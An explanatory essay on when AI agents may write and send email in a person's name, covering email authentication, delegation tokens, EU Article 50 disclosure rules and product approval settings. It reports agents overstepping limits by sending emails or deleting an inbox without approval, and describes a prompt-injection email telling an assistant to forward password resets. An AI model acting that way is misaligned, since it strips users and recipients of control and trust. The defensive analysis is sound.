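# Should AI agents ever write messages in a real person's name?

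## What it means for an agent to write in someone's name

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as produce text. With access to an email account, it can read incoming messages, find a free slot in a calendar, write a reply and send it. Recipients usually see a person's name on the message and assume it came from that person. People disagree about when this is acceptable, and their answers depend largely on who wrote the message, who sent it, whose name is on it, and what the reader believes as a result.

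### Maria, Tom and David

Suppose Maria, who buys parts for a small manufacturer, asks her agent to move Thursday's meeting with Tom, a supplier, to Monday. Maria is the user, the person who gives the agent its instructions, and Tom is the recipient. The named person is whoever the message appears to come from, who may be Maria or someone else, such as her colleague David. The agent can carry out her request in at least six ways.

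| Step | Who wrote | Who sent | Who is named | What Tom believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent drafts and Maria sends | The agent, perhaps with Maria's edits | Maria | Maria | Maria wrote and sent it |
| 2. The agent sends from Maria's account after she approves the text | The agent | The agent, on her approval | Maria | Maria wrote and sent it |
| 3. The agent sends from Maria's account without asking | The agent | The agent | Maria | Maria wrote and sent it |
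| 4. The agent writes as "Maria's AI agent" | The agent | The agent | The agent, acting for Maria | An AI system is writing for Maria |
| 5. The agent writes as David, who Maria says has agreed | The agent | The agent, from Maria's account | David | David wrote and sent it |
| 6. The agent forges David's address | The agent | The agent | David | David wrote it and sent it from his own account |

Tom believes the same thing in steps 1 to 3, and it is never quite true. In drafting, Maria sends the agent's text herself, so Tom is wrong only about who chose the words. She had the chance to read them and presented them as hers. If the agent sends the text after she approves it, little changes except who sent it. If the agent sends it without asking, Tom may also be wrong about what Maria said. She wanted the meeting moved, but she hasn't seen the message, and the agent may have added that she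 is unwell or that she looks forward to signing the new contract. Delegated sending means that the agent sends messages from the named person's own account with that person's authority, whether or not the person has approved the text.

The steps from drafting to forgery do not get steadily worse. Writing as "Maria's AI agent" is in the middle of the scale, yet Tom is better informed there than at any other step, because the agent discloses that an AI system wrote the message and for whom.

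In David's case, the named person is not the user. The message comes from Maria's account, but Tom sees David's name at the top and bottom. If David agreed to this, Tom is still mistaken about who wrote to him, though David has little to complain about. If David did not agree, this is impersonation, which means leading a recipient to believe that a message comes from a named person who did not authorise it. Tom sees the same message either way, and the agent has only Maria's word that David agreed.

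Forging David's address is spoofing, which means falsifying the technical sender details so that a message seems to come from another person's address. Security specialists distinguish spoofing from impersonation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists them as separate techniques and includes impersonation by attackers who have broken into real accounts. A message can therefore deceive Tom about who wrote it even if its sender details are real.

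### How an email names its sender

An email can identify its sender in several places, and most readers look at one or two of them. *RFC 5322* (Resnick, 2008) specifies the email format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The From field holds the address of the author, which the standard defines as the "person(s) or system(s) responsible for the writing of the message". The display name is optional free text beside that address, and it is often the only thing a phone shows. A separate Sender field holds the address of whoever transmitted the message.

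Resnick illustrates the difference with a secretary who sends a message for someone else. The secretary's address goes in the Sender field and the other person's address goes in the From field. When the author also sends the message, the Sender field should be left out, so its absence means that one party did both.

This also applies to the agent that sends from Maria's account without asking. If Maria counts as the author because she is responsible for the message, then the agent is in the secretary's position and the Sender field ought to identify it. If the agent counts as the author, then Maria's address should not be in the From field, since Resnick advises against putting anyone there except the authors. Normally, the agent has no address of its own, it uses Maria's, and the Sender field stays empty. Read literally, the standard implies that Maria both wrote and sent such a message.

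The people who designed these fields considered non-human senders. RFC 822, an earlier standard reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *SENDER / RESENT-SENDER*, defined the Sender field as the authenticated identity of the "AGENT (person, system or process)" that sends the message. Bernstein, whose notes on mail headers include an example with a boss in From and a secretary in Sender, compares that definition with its replacement, which drops the word "authenticated" and has the field merely "specif[y] the mailbox" of the transmitting agent.

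Nobody has since supplied the missing safeguard, a way to authenticate email's Sender field. In an IETF mailing-list discussion about how a secretary could securely answer a boss's mail, John Levine remarked that this was rather outside the scope of the organisation's standards. *Need for secured email delegation workflow* (2017) replied that the secretary was exactly why email had a separate Sender field. Its writer conceded that the field had never had authentication protections and doubted that anyone knew how to provide them at scale.

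In commercial mail services, settings determine whether recipients can see that a secretary sent a message from someone else's account. Google's *Sender attribution controls Gmail* (2020) calls a person with permission to use someone else's mailbox a delegate. By default, Gmail showed recipients both the account owner and the delegate, but administrators could change this. One reason to hide the delegate was to have customers give every reply from a shared customer-service address equal weight, without knowing which employee had sent it. Brown University's *Sent by settings for delegates and shared mailboxes* explains to staff that when the delegate is hidden, the email looks as though it came directly from the account. Microsoft offers the same choice through two permissions. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Send as or Send on-behalf of another account*, "send on behalf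 of" shows the recipient both accounts, while "send as" shows only the borrowed one.

An agent that writes from Maria's account and leaves no trace of itself is thus doing what a human assistant with "send as" permission could already do. That is a precedent for steps 2 and 3, but it is weaker than it looks, because the human assistant is a colleague who can be asked later what she wrote and why, and who would probably hesitate before inventing an illness.

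### What the authentication checks establish

For most of the history of email, anyone could type any address into the From field. Mail servers now run three checks that make this harder.

With the first, SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. But the address SPF checks is a return address used between servers, and Microsoft's *What do we mean when we refer to the 'sender'* points out that mail programs normally do not display it. A fraudster can therefore pass SPF with his own domain while showing Tom a different one.

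With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature against a public key that the domain owner has published. But the signing domain can differ from the one Tom sees, so a valid signature alone does not prove who sent the message either.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes that gap. Herr and Levine define the current version in *RFC 9989*, which the IETF published on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the domain in the From field. One mode requires an exact match; the other, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, also accepts other domains under the same organisation. The owner also publishes a request that receiving servers take no action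 on messages that fail, quarantine them, or reject them, but the servers can ignore it.

Now suppose the agent forges David's address and sends the message from an outside server. That server is not on the company's SPF list and does not have the company's DKIM key. The message may pass SPF or DKIM for another domain, but it passes neither for David's, so it fails DMARC. If the company has asked mail providers to reject such messages and Tom's provider does so, Tom never sees the message.

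The result can be different if the agent forges David's address from inside the company. Maria and David share a domain, and DMARC validates only the domain. Herr and Levine state that the checks do not validate the part of the address before the @ sign. The company's outgoing server therefore has to detect that someone logged in as Maria is sending as David. *RFC 6409* (Gellens and Klensin, 2011), the standard for such servers, requires them by default to authenticate whoever submits mail. Checking that the address on the message belongs to that login is optional, as is adding a Sender field with Maria's address. If the server does neither, the forged message goes out with the company's genuine signature and passes DMARC.

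Messages that an agent sends through Maria's login pass all three checks, because the server is on the company's list, the signature is valid, and the domains match. They pass whether Maria approved every word, never saw the message, or had told the agent to stop writing to Tom. The checks also pass in step 5, because David's name is in the display name, which Herr and Levine put outside DMARC's scope, although they describe false display names as an increasingly common form of attack.

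The developers of DMARC considered ways to check the person as well as the domain. They decided against testing the Sender field, partly because mail programs handle it so inconsistently that a reader might never see what had been tested. They also considered S/MIME, in which individual users sign their mail, but judged distributing the keys too burdensome. Even S/MIME would not have helped Tom much, since an agent with full access to Maria's mail program could presumably sign with her key.

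Stricter checks also led mailing lists to rewrite the From field so that receiving servers would not reject the messages they passed on, as *RFC 9057* explains (Crocker, 2021). That field now largely records who handled a message, and Crocker proposed a new Author field to preserve the name of the person who wrote it. A DMARC pass shows that the owner of a domain permitted the use of that domain, but email has no standard check for whether a particular person authorised a particular message.

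### Access and authority

Access is what a login makes technically possible, while authority is permission from the named person that covers the message in question. An agent can have either without the other. If Maria connected an agent to her mailbox to sort newsletters, it may well be able to offer Tom a new contract from her account, but it has no authority to do so. If David really did tell Maria to write to Tom for him, the agent in step 5 has authority to use his name but no access to his account.

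The technology through which agents obtain access tends to blur the distinction. Many services use OAuth, a framework that lets a person admit a program to an account without handing over the password. The program receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, separate two arrangements. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the service can see that it is acting for the user. In what they call impersonation, the service cannot tell the program from the user. (This is a narrower, technical sense of the word: the user may have fully authorised it.)

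Agents often work in the second way. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warned that agents' actions are often indistinguishable from their users' own, which leaves gaps in accountability. *RFC 8693* already allows a token to name the user and the agent separately. But *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, found no widely deployed token format with an explicit chain of delegation that others could verify cryptographically. Better tokens would in any case help Maria's mail provider before they helped Tom, because the provider sees the token and Tom sees only the email.

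*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions needed for the specific action. Tom would need to verify much the same things, but he can't do so from an ordinary email.

The last item on that list is the hardest, and email is only part of the reason. Maria told her agent in one sentence to move the meeting with Tom. That surely covers proposing Monday. It may cover Tuesday if Tom is busy on Monday, and it probably does not cover agreeing to Tom's suggestion that they skip the meeting and settle the price by email. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), turning a plain-language task into a permission that software can enforce is an unsolved problem. Without such limits, an agent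 holds general powers that it can reuse from one task to the next. Some designs tie permission to a single act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, called SUDP, that binds the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation. That suits cases where Maria approves a particular text, but it is less useful when she has an agent precisely to avoid being asked.

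### Human precedents and four views

People wrote in one another's names long before software did. A ghostwriter writes a speech and the speaker approves it, which is close to drafting. A secretary who signs a letter "p.p." puts her own signature beside her employer's name, which shows the reader that a second person was involved, but a secretary who answers from the employer's account may leave no such sign. The comparison with agents is loose, because audiences broadly know that politicians have speechwriters, whereas Tom may have no reason to suspect that someone else wrote a two-line email about Monday.

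There are four competing views on where to draw the line. The strictest is that an agent should always write as itself, as "Maria's AI agent" does, which is close in spirit to the European Union's rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. A more permissive view is that the agent may draft in Maria's name but a person must send the message, so that someone has at least had the text in front of them first. A third view is that the named person's permission is enough, by analogy with agency law, the law on when one person may act for another. The agent could then write as David if David had really agreed. The fourth is that only harmful deception should be forbidden, so each of the six messages would be judged by whether Tom, David or anyone else could be hurt by what Tom wrongly believes.

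## The view that an agent should always write as itself

On the strictest of the four views, Maria's agent may write to Tom only under its own name. Its emails would come from "Maria's AI agent" even if Maria had approved every word or David had agreed to let it use his name. Someone can accept that messages sent in a person's name are sometimes harmless and still hold this view, because they think Tom should not have to guess who or what is writing to him.

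### Why a separate identity helps

Suppose the email says that Maria is unwell. If she wrote it, she knows whether it is true. If the agent wrote it, the illness may be a plausible excuse that a language model supplied. The difference matters more when the email accepts a price, because Tom has to decide whether to rely on the message or telephone Maria first. In the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains guidelines on the EU's disclosure duty, the Commission gives much the same reason for the duty. People who know that they are dealing with an AI system can make informed decisions about its output and adjust how far they trust it. (They may also come to distrust accurate messages, a cost that experimenters have tried to measure.)

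A separate identity also helps when something goes wrong. An agent that uses Maria's account leaves its messages among her own in her sent folder. If an email from that account accepted Tom's price, Maria could say the agent wrote it, even if she wrote it herself and now regrets it, and Tom could not prove otherwise. If the agent had its own address at the company's domain, the From field would correctly identify it, the company could keep a record of what it sent, and anyone who lost confidence in it could close its address without closing Maria's.

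Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends a similar approach for public services and businesses that expect to hear from their customers' agents. He says they should first ask who sent a request, then check the agent operator's digital signature, and turn away agents without one. But he expects many agents to work through the customer's ordinary browser or app, where an organisation may be unable to tell them from the customer. These checks identify agents that declare themselves, but an unlabelled message could still come from a person or a machine.

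Perhaps the best argument for the view is that a rule without exceptions is easy to check. An auditor with a log of the agent's outgoing mail can look for the label without knowing what Maria asked for, whether David agreed, or what Tom stood to lose. The agent doesn't need to know these things either. If the rule made an exception for people who had agreed, the agent would need to confirm that David had, and if it made one for harmless messages, the agent would need to predict their effects on people it knows little about.

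This simple rule has drawbacks. If Maria dictates two sentences and the agent sends them unchanged, the label may lead Tom to think that the agent composed them. If half the emails in his inbox are labeled, he may also stop noticing the labels. The Commission acknowledges this second problem, which designers call "banner blindness", and asks for disclosures in proportion to the context.

### What Article 50 requires

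The fullest legal version of the view is in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The article's first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that those people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The next day, Dent (2026) reported in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* that the new rules were enforceable across the bloc.

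According to the European Commission, the duty applies when four conditions hold together:

1. The system is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply is not.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, which means that information or actions can pass in both directions. A single exchange is enough, and the system may start it. A spam filter does not interact in this sense.
3. The interaction is direct. The system itself communicates with the person, and nobody stands between them to pass on its output.
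4. The other party is a natural person, and not just another machine.

An agent that can email Tom and answer his reply meets all four conditions. If Tom also had an agent, and the two agents chose Monday without either person reading the exchange, the fourth condition would not be met.

The law makes an exception for systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime. It makes another for interactions in which it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this second exception narrowly and says there should be "almost no doubt left". Tom's general knowledge that companies use AI agents would not be enough.

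The Commission says that agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as their artificial nature, because recipients need to know who delegated authority and who is accountable. The tasks it lists include managing correspondence. If a provider cannot predict whether an agent will encounter people, it should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter them.

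The guidelines' examples of adequate disclosure include an email from an AI agent with an AI label at the top. A notice in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark that only software can read, or a vague reference to an "assistant" does not count as adequate. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the agent must also say it is an AI whenever somebody asks.

The duty to inform Tom falls on the provider, the company that develops the agent, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Maria's employer only uses the agent, so it is a "deployer". Article 50 gives deployers different duties, such as labelling deepfakes and certain texts published to inform the public, and these do not cover an email about Thursday's meeting. Maria does not count as a separate deployer because she is an employee following instructions. Her employer would also be the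 provider if it had built the agent in-house.

The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers, but the provider's duties still apply. An agent that writes to Maria's sister about a birthday should therefore introduce itself, although Maria breaks no rule in Article 50 if it doesn't.

The case is harder if Maria tells the agent to leave the label off. The Commission holds the provider responsible for informing people, regardless of who uses the system. That seems to require a label the user cannot simply switch off, which is a considerable demand on a product that many people buy to write in their name.

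Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. But the Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, as the leading AI companies often do. Tom could also lodge a complaint.

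### From the May draft to the July text

The European Commission published a draft of the guidelines on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June (*Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act*, 2026). That draft, the *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, already included the email with a label at the top, but it required an agent to disclose only itself. The July text made four changes that affect Maria's agent.

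| | May draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent discloses | That it is an AI | That it is an AI, and the person it acts for |
| Human involvement | No duty where a person passes on the AI's output | The same, but the mere possibility of human review is not enough; people must have "properly reviewed and sent" the AI's text |
| When somebody asks | The Commission encourages disclosure | Providers must ensure disclosure |
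| The "obvious" exception | Several factors to weigh | The same factors, read restrictively |

The requirement to name the person matters most here, and it is also the most open to challenge. Article 50 requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The requirement to name Maria as well is the Commission's interpretation, and its guidelines are non-binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a provider could argue before it that "You are talking to an AI" satisfies the law. The guidelines still carry weight in the meantime. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

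On 20 July the Commission approved the content of the guidelines but did not formally adopt them. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) left formal adoption until all the language versions were ready, and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. Article 50 applied before that, so for a time providers had to obey a law whose official guidance was not yet formally applicable. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, so formal adoption had probably happened by then. The page gives 20 July as the date of publication but no date for formal adoption.

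### Applying the rule to Maria's messages

If the agent drafts the message and Maria sends it, no one has a duty to tell Tom anything. He is dealing with Maria, and the agent is like a tool that helps customer-service staff write replies, which the European Commission gives as an example of indirect interaction. Another part of Article 50 may still require the agent's provider to put a machine-readable mark in the text, but Tom would not see it. The law is more lenient here than the strict view, at least if "write" includes drafting. A defender of the strict view could reply that Maria made the words hers by reading and sending them.

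The exclusion applies less clearly when Maria approves the text and the agent sends it. It covers text that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as "the main interlocutors". Maria has reviewed the text, and pressing "approve" is much like pressing "send", since software transmits the message either way. The exclusion would probably cover that one email. If the agent then handles Tom's replies on its own, Maria is hardly the main interlocutor any more, and the agent should say that it is an AI.

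The word "properly" could matter as much as "sent", but the Commission does not define it for email. For published articles, which come under a different rule, it describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and excludes superficial checks such as spell-checking. By that standard, Maria would not have properly reviewed twenty messages that she approved with one click.

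The guidelines clearly cover an agent that sends email from Maria's account without asking her. Commercial products can already do this. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes a feature users can enable that lets Claude send, answer and forward Gmail messages without their approval. The entry records no actual incidents. Under the guidelines, an email sent to Tom this way should tell him that an AI agent is writing on Maria's behalf.

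An email from "Maria's AI agent" does both, but one from "Maria's assistant" would not, because a reader could think the assistant is human.

When the agent writes as David, his consent does not affect the duty, since neither exception mentions consent. The duty exists to inform Tom, so David cannot waive it for him. If the agent sends the message on its own, it must identify itself and name the person it acts for. It is unclear whether that person is Maria, who gave the instruction, or David, on whose behalf it is writing. "An AI agent writing for David at Maria's request" would be accurate if David had agreed, but the agent has only Maria's word that he did.

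A label would not excuse the message with David's forged address, because "AI agent acting for David" is false if David never agreed. The Commission also points out that a use of AI can meet the transparency duties and still be unlawful.

### Can a labelled email be signed "Maria"?

A label at the top of an email does not settle whose name belongs at the bottom. Suppose Tom reads "An AI agent wrote and sent this message for Maria", then two lines about Monday, then "Best wishes, Maria". He has all the information the Commission asks for before he reaches the signature. A regulator would probably accept this. People could understand the name at the end as they do a printed signature on a letter from a bank.

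But the signature contradicts the label, and the label is easier to lose. Tom's phone may show him only a display name and a subject line, or he may forward the lower half of the email to a colleague, who will see a message from Maria. First-person sentences add to the problem, because "I checked with our warehouse" followed by her name implies that Maria did the checking. The European Commission requires disclosure that avoids any risk of deception and warns against human-like representations that may mislead, so a provider that relied on the label alone would risk failing to comply. The strict view is simpler. It holds that the display name and the signature should both be the agent's, perhaps as "AI agent for Maria", which is the nearest equivalent to a secretary's "p.p.".

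Agents that already email strangers vary a good deal in how they identify themselves. The philosopher Henry Shevlin received a message about one of his papers and learned only in its second paragraph that a language model had written it, Fast Company reported. He found out before he could reply, but a label at the top would have told him before he started reading. Another AI researcher, Cameron Berg, heard from "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*. A made-up name like this does not impersonate any real person, but it can still make a reader picture one, so "write as itself" has to mean more than "do not borrow somebody else's name".

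### What disclosure leaves open

An agent can say it is an AI and still leave the recipient unsure who is responsible for it. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published an email whose sender introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, "not a person operating one". By its own account, someone had given it a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It had three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

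Those rules would prevent the agent from impersonating its operator, but they would not require it to name the operator, and in its opening it wrote only of "my operator". They also require the agent to be honest about what it is only when asked, although this agent volunteered the information. The Commission's version of the rule is better on both counts because it requires agents to disclose what they are from the start and to name the person behind them.

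*When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email that Kgomo received in September 2026 from "Christopher", an agent on iLands, a service that can give agents their own email addresses. Christopher disclosed that it was an AI, criticised the positioning of a publishing tool called Caveat and offered to write a memo about it. Kgomo was troubled that the email did not name a person behind it. He could not tell whether a person had used software to approach him or the software had decided to approach him on a person's behalf, and he wondered who would take responsibility if he answered. He also describes an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from "Sam Ellis", who introduced itself as an AI agent and journalist and mentioned a human operator who reviewed publication decisions. Kgomo notes that the screenshot of that email does not establish who sent it.

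That last problem affects every label. A fraudster can write "I am Maria's AI agent, and our bank details have changed" as easily as "I am Maria". Tom may even find the first version more believable, because he would expect an agent to write from an unfamiliar address. The European Commission suggests that agents prove their identity where feasible, for example with credentials held in the EU's planned digital identity wallets, which could also record what an agent has authority to do. Until Tom's email program can check such credentials, he has to rely on the sender to label messages honestly.

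An agent that signs as itself can still send a message that nobody authorized. One user has reported that an agent emailed an embassy unasked and signed the message as an AI. The account is unconfirmed and is weak evidence of how agents usually behave, but the same thing could easily happen to anyone whose agent has access to email. The embassy's staff would have known from the signature that a person did not write the message, but they could still have assumed that somebody wanted it sent to them.

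Naming the user would not have solved this, and might have made it worse. A recipient who reads "An AI agent acting for Maria" will understand that Maria has delegated something. If she asked the agent only to look up visa requirements and it wrote to the consul about her travel plans, the label would correctly identify the agent but mislead the consul about what she had asked it to do. An official could reasonably put the email in her file.

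Loosemore therefore treats authority as a separate check. Once an organisation knows who operates an agent, it should ask whether the person's permission covers the exact action and whether that permission has expired or been cancelled. Before the agent does anything unusual or irreversible, the organisation should ask the person to confirm it. Banks and government departments could build these checks into their systems. Tom can only phone Maria, but a label at least gives him a reason to do so when an email from her agent surprises him.

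But he would be checking after the message had arrived, which for the embassy email would have been too late to prevent an approach to a foreign government that the user didn't want. If the user had had to read the email before it went out, it would probably never have been sent, labelled or not.

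## The view that an agent may draft but a person must send

On the second view, Maria's agent may write messages in her name, but she must read and send them to Tom herself. Strictly, that allows only the first of the six steps, where the agent leaves a draft and Maria presses "send". Most people who hold the view would probably also accept the second step, where she approves the exact text and the agent sends it. They object to any message she has not seen, even a harmless one. They don't ask for a label, because Tom gets an email that Maria has read and chosen to send.

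### The case for stopping at the draft

A mistake in a draft is easy to fix. If the agent wrongly writes that Maria is unwell, she can delete the sentence. Once Tom has read it, she can only send a correction, which comes from the same account as the mistake. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early browser-based agent, lists mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" among the risks that led the company to add confirmation prompts. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a post on the commentary blog The AI Downside, draws a sharper contrast, describing reading as recoverable, unlike sending. It is right about sending, but reading isn't always recoverable, since an agent may keep copies of confidential mail.

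The other main argument is that a person who sends a message takes responsibility for it. When Maria reads the agent's text and sends it, she adopts it as her own, much as a minister adopts a speechwriter's lines by delivering them. If she read and sent an acceptance of Tom's price, she can't tell him next week that it was the agent who accepted. Tom still wrongly thinks she chose the words, but what he needs to know before he ships the parts is that she stands behind them, and she does. The EU's exclusion for text that people have properly reviewed and sent fits this argument.

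Security is another reason to require that a person send the message, and it would hold even if agents never made honest mistakes. In *Agentic Email*, the software developer Fowler (2026) applies the programmer Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent is dangerous when it combines untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside world. An email agent has all three. Anyone can write to Maria, so anyone can put instructions in front of her agent. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant to say that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted. An agent that cannot send anything cannot forward them. It could still be tricked into drafting something harmful, but Maria would have a chance to notice before sending it.

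### Three incidents from 2026

People who favour this view can point to several recent cases, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The best documented case involves Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant made by Spear Street Technology. In August, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said publicly that it had sent an "innocuous" email on her behalf without checking with her first. She disconnected her email and wrote that "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), the company later responded that it took testers' worries about security seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions. This response is consistent with her account but doesn't confirm its details. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* refers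 to "emails", but its summary is AI-generated, and the Incident Database records only one. The OECD entry classes the case as a hazard because nobody had documented actual harm.

Instinct's makers never hid that it acts by itself. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised a few days after the incident, calls it an "autonomous personal assistant that acts on your behalf". Stanton had chosen to use such a product and had given it access to her mailbox, but she says she had not agreed to that email.

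The evidence for the September case is much weaker. A Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without being asked. The story spread after Katie Miller shared screenshots on X on 20 September, in a post that drew more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that the email was sent, and Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) likewise presented the story as the user's claim. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it had done. Even if genuine, they are poor evidence, because a chatbot can describe actions it never took. The email itself, with its full headers, would be far better evidence. The user's permission settings would also help,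 since ChatGPT can be set to act without asking.

In the third story, from July, ChatGPT reportedly emailed a request to three lawyers in one thread, where each could presumably see that the user had approached the other two. This too is best treated as an allegation. If it is true, the mistake was writing to the lawyers together, since the user may have wanted to contact all three and may have had no complaint about the wording.

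### Permission, recipients and content

These stories describe different failures, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

Stanton complained that the assistant had no permission to send. The FBI story, if true, is the same kind of failure. Any step that reliably makes the agent stop and wait for the user's answer would prevent it. The user would hardly have to read the message, because seeing "Send to the FBI?" would be enough to decide.

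In the lawyers' thread, the mistake was in who received the message. An approval prompt helps here only if it shows every address and makes clear whether the agent is sending one message to three people or three separate messages. Someone who checks the text carefully but only glances at the first recipient's name could easily approve the message.

Failures of content, such as an invented illness, are harder to catch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) considers another example, in which an agent with access to someone's email types private information into an online form where the user didn't expect it. To catch errors like these, Maria has to read the whole message and know enough to recognise what is false or confidential. She knows whether she is ill, but she may not remember what discount Tom offered in March. None of the three incidents, as described, is mainly about false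 content, so they are better evidence that an agent should ask before sending than that a person should read every line.

### How products put approval before sending

The most restrictive design gives the agent no way to send messages. Fowler describes a person who runs an agent with read-only access to email and no internet connection. The agent writes proposed replies into a text file for its owner to read. The file is plain text so that nobody can hide instructions in the formatting. Fowler admits that this agent is far less capable than one with full access.

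Commercial products can come close to this by separating drafting from sending. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the listing for Claude's Gmail connector, shows separate tools for drafting, replying, forwarding and sending. A user can disable individual tools, so Maria could leave drafting on and turn the other three off. Until August 2026 she would not have needed to because, as 9to5Google noted, the connector could not send email. When a reporter tested Google's Gemini for TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, it replied that it could not send messages directly but could help draft them.

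An employer can also impose the limit. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* explains that administrators can disable particular Google actions in ChatGPT, and that a company's Google administrator can refuse to approve the permissions those actions need. Refusing the permissions is the stronger control, because Google enforces it regardless of what ChatGPT does.

Most products instead let the agent send but make it ask first. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that, by default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, Claude can do so without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions" and tells users who want to approve emails themselves to choose Manual mode or, where available, an "Always ask"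 setting. An earlier version of the page described the same default without the exception for Auto mode.

In ChatGPT, whether the agent may send a message itself depends on a permission setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, although not every account or app offers all of them.

| Setting | What happens when Maria asks ChatGPT to email Tom |
|---|---|
| Always ask | It asks before reading her mail and before sending |
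| Allow read actions | It reads without asking, but asks before sending |
| Allow low-risk actions | It sends without asking if it rates the email low-risk; otherwise it may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | It can send without asking |

When ChatGPT asks, it shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. Maria can decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, allow similar actions in future, so that one approval can cover many actions. OpenAI does not offer the broadest option, "Always allow", to members of employer-managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

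TechRadar's reporter used one of these cards. He clicked "Details" to see the exact email, then "Allow" to send it, and it arrived seconds later. The card apparently didn't show the text until he clicked "Details", so a less careful user could have approved the email without reading it.

With an allowed-recipient list, Maria or her employer would instead name the addresses or domains the agent may write to, and the software would block or ask about messages to anyone else. The FBI would presumably not be on the list. The lawyers probably would be, so the list would also need a rule about which people may appear on the same message. Neither company's help pages describe such a list. OpenAI lets users create tasks that start when an email arrives from a particular sender, but that condition doesn't limit whom the agent may write to.

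Delayed sending gives a person time to change their mind. Anthropic's *Superhuman Mail*, a listing for a connector to another email program, includes one tool for sending a draft and another for undoing a send. Email programs usually offer "undo" by holding a message for a few seconds. That helps somebody who spots a mistake just after sending, but it doesn't help Maria much if the agent writes to Tom while she is asleep. Holding messages for an hour and notifying her would be more useful. But a message would still go out if she missed the notification, and people who hold this view want her to approve it first.

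### How often agents ask

Software can enforce the rule that an agent must ask before sending by blocking the send button, a developer can train the model to follow the rule, or a user can simply instruct the agent to ask. An instruction is the weakest of these safeguards. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to ask permission before doing anything, but it deleted much of her inbox anyway, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts. The agent did not send any messages, but one that ignores "ask before you delete" could also ignore "ask before you send".

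In July 2025, OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use connected accounts, followed its training to ask for confirmation before actions that required it. The agent asked 91.0% of the time overall and 99.9% of the time before "high-stakes communications". OpenAI considers the overall figure an underestimate because many apparent failures were scoring errors. Two versions of the earlier Operator agent scored 90.8% and 92.1% on the same measure. OpenAI had previously reported 92% and 94% for them, so small differences between these numbers probably mean little.

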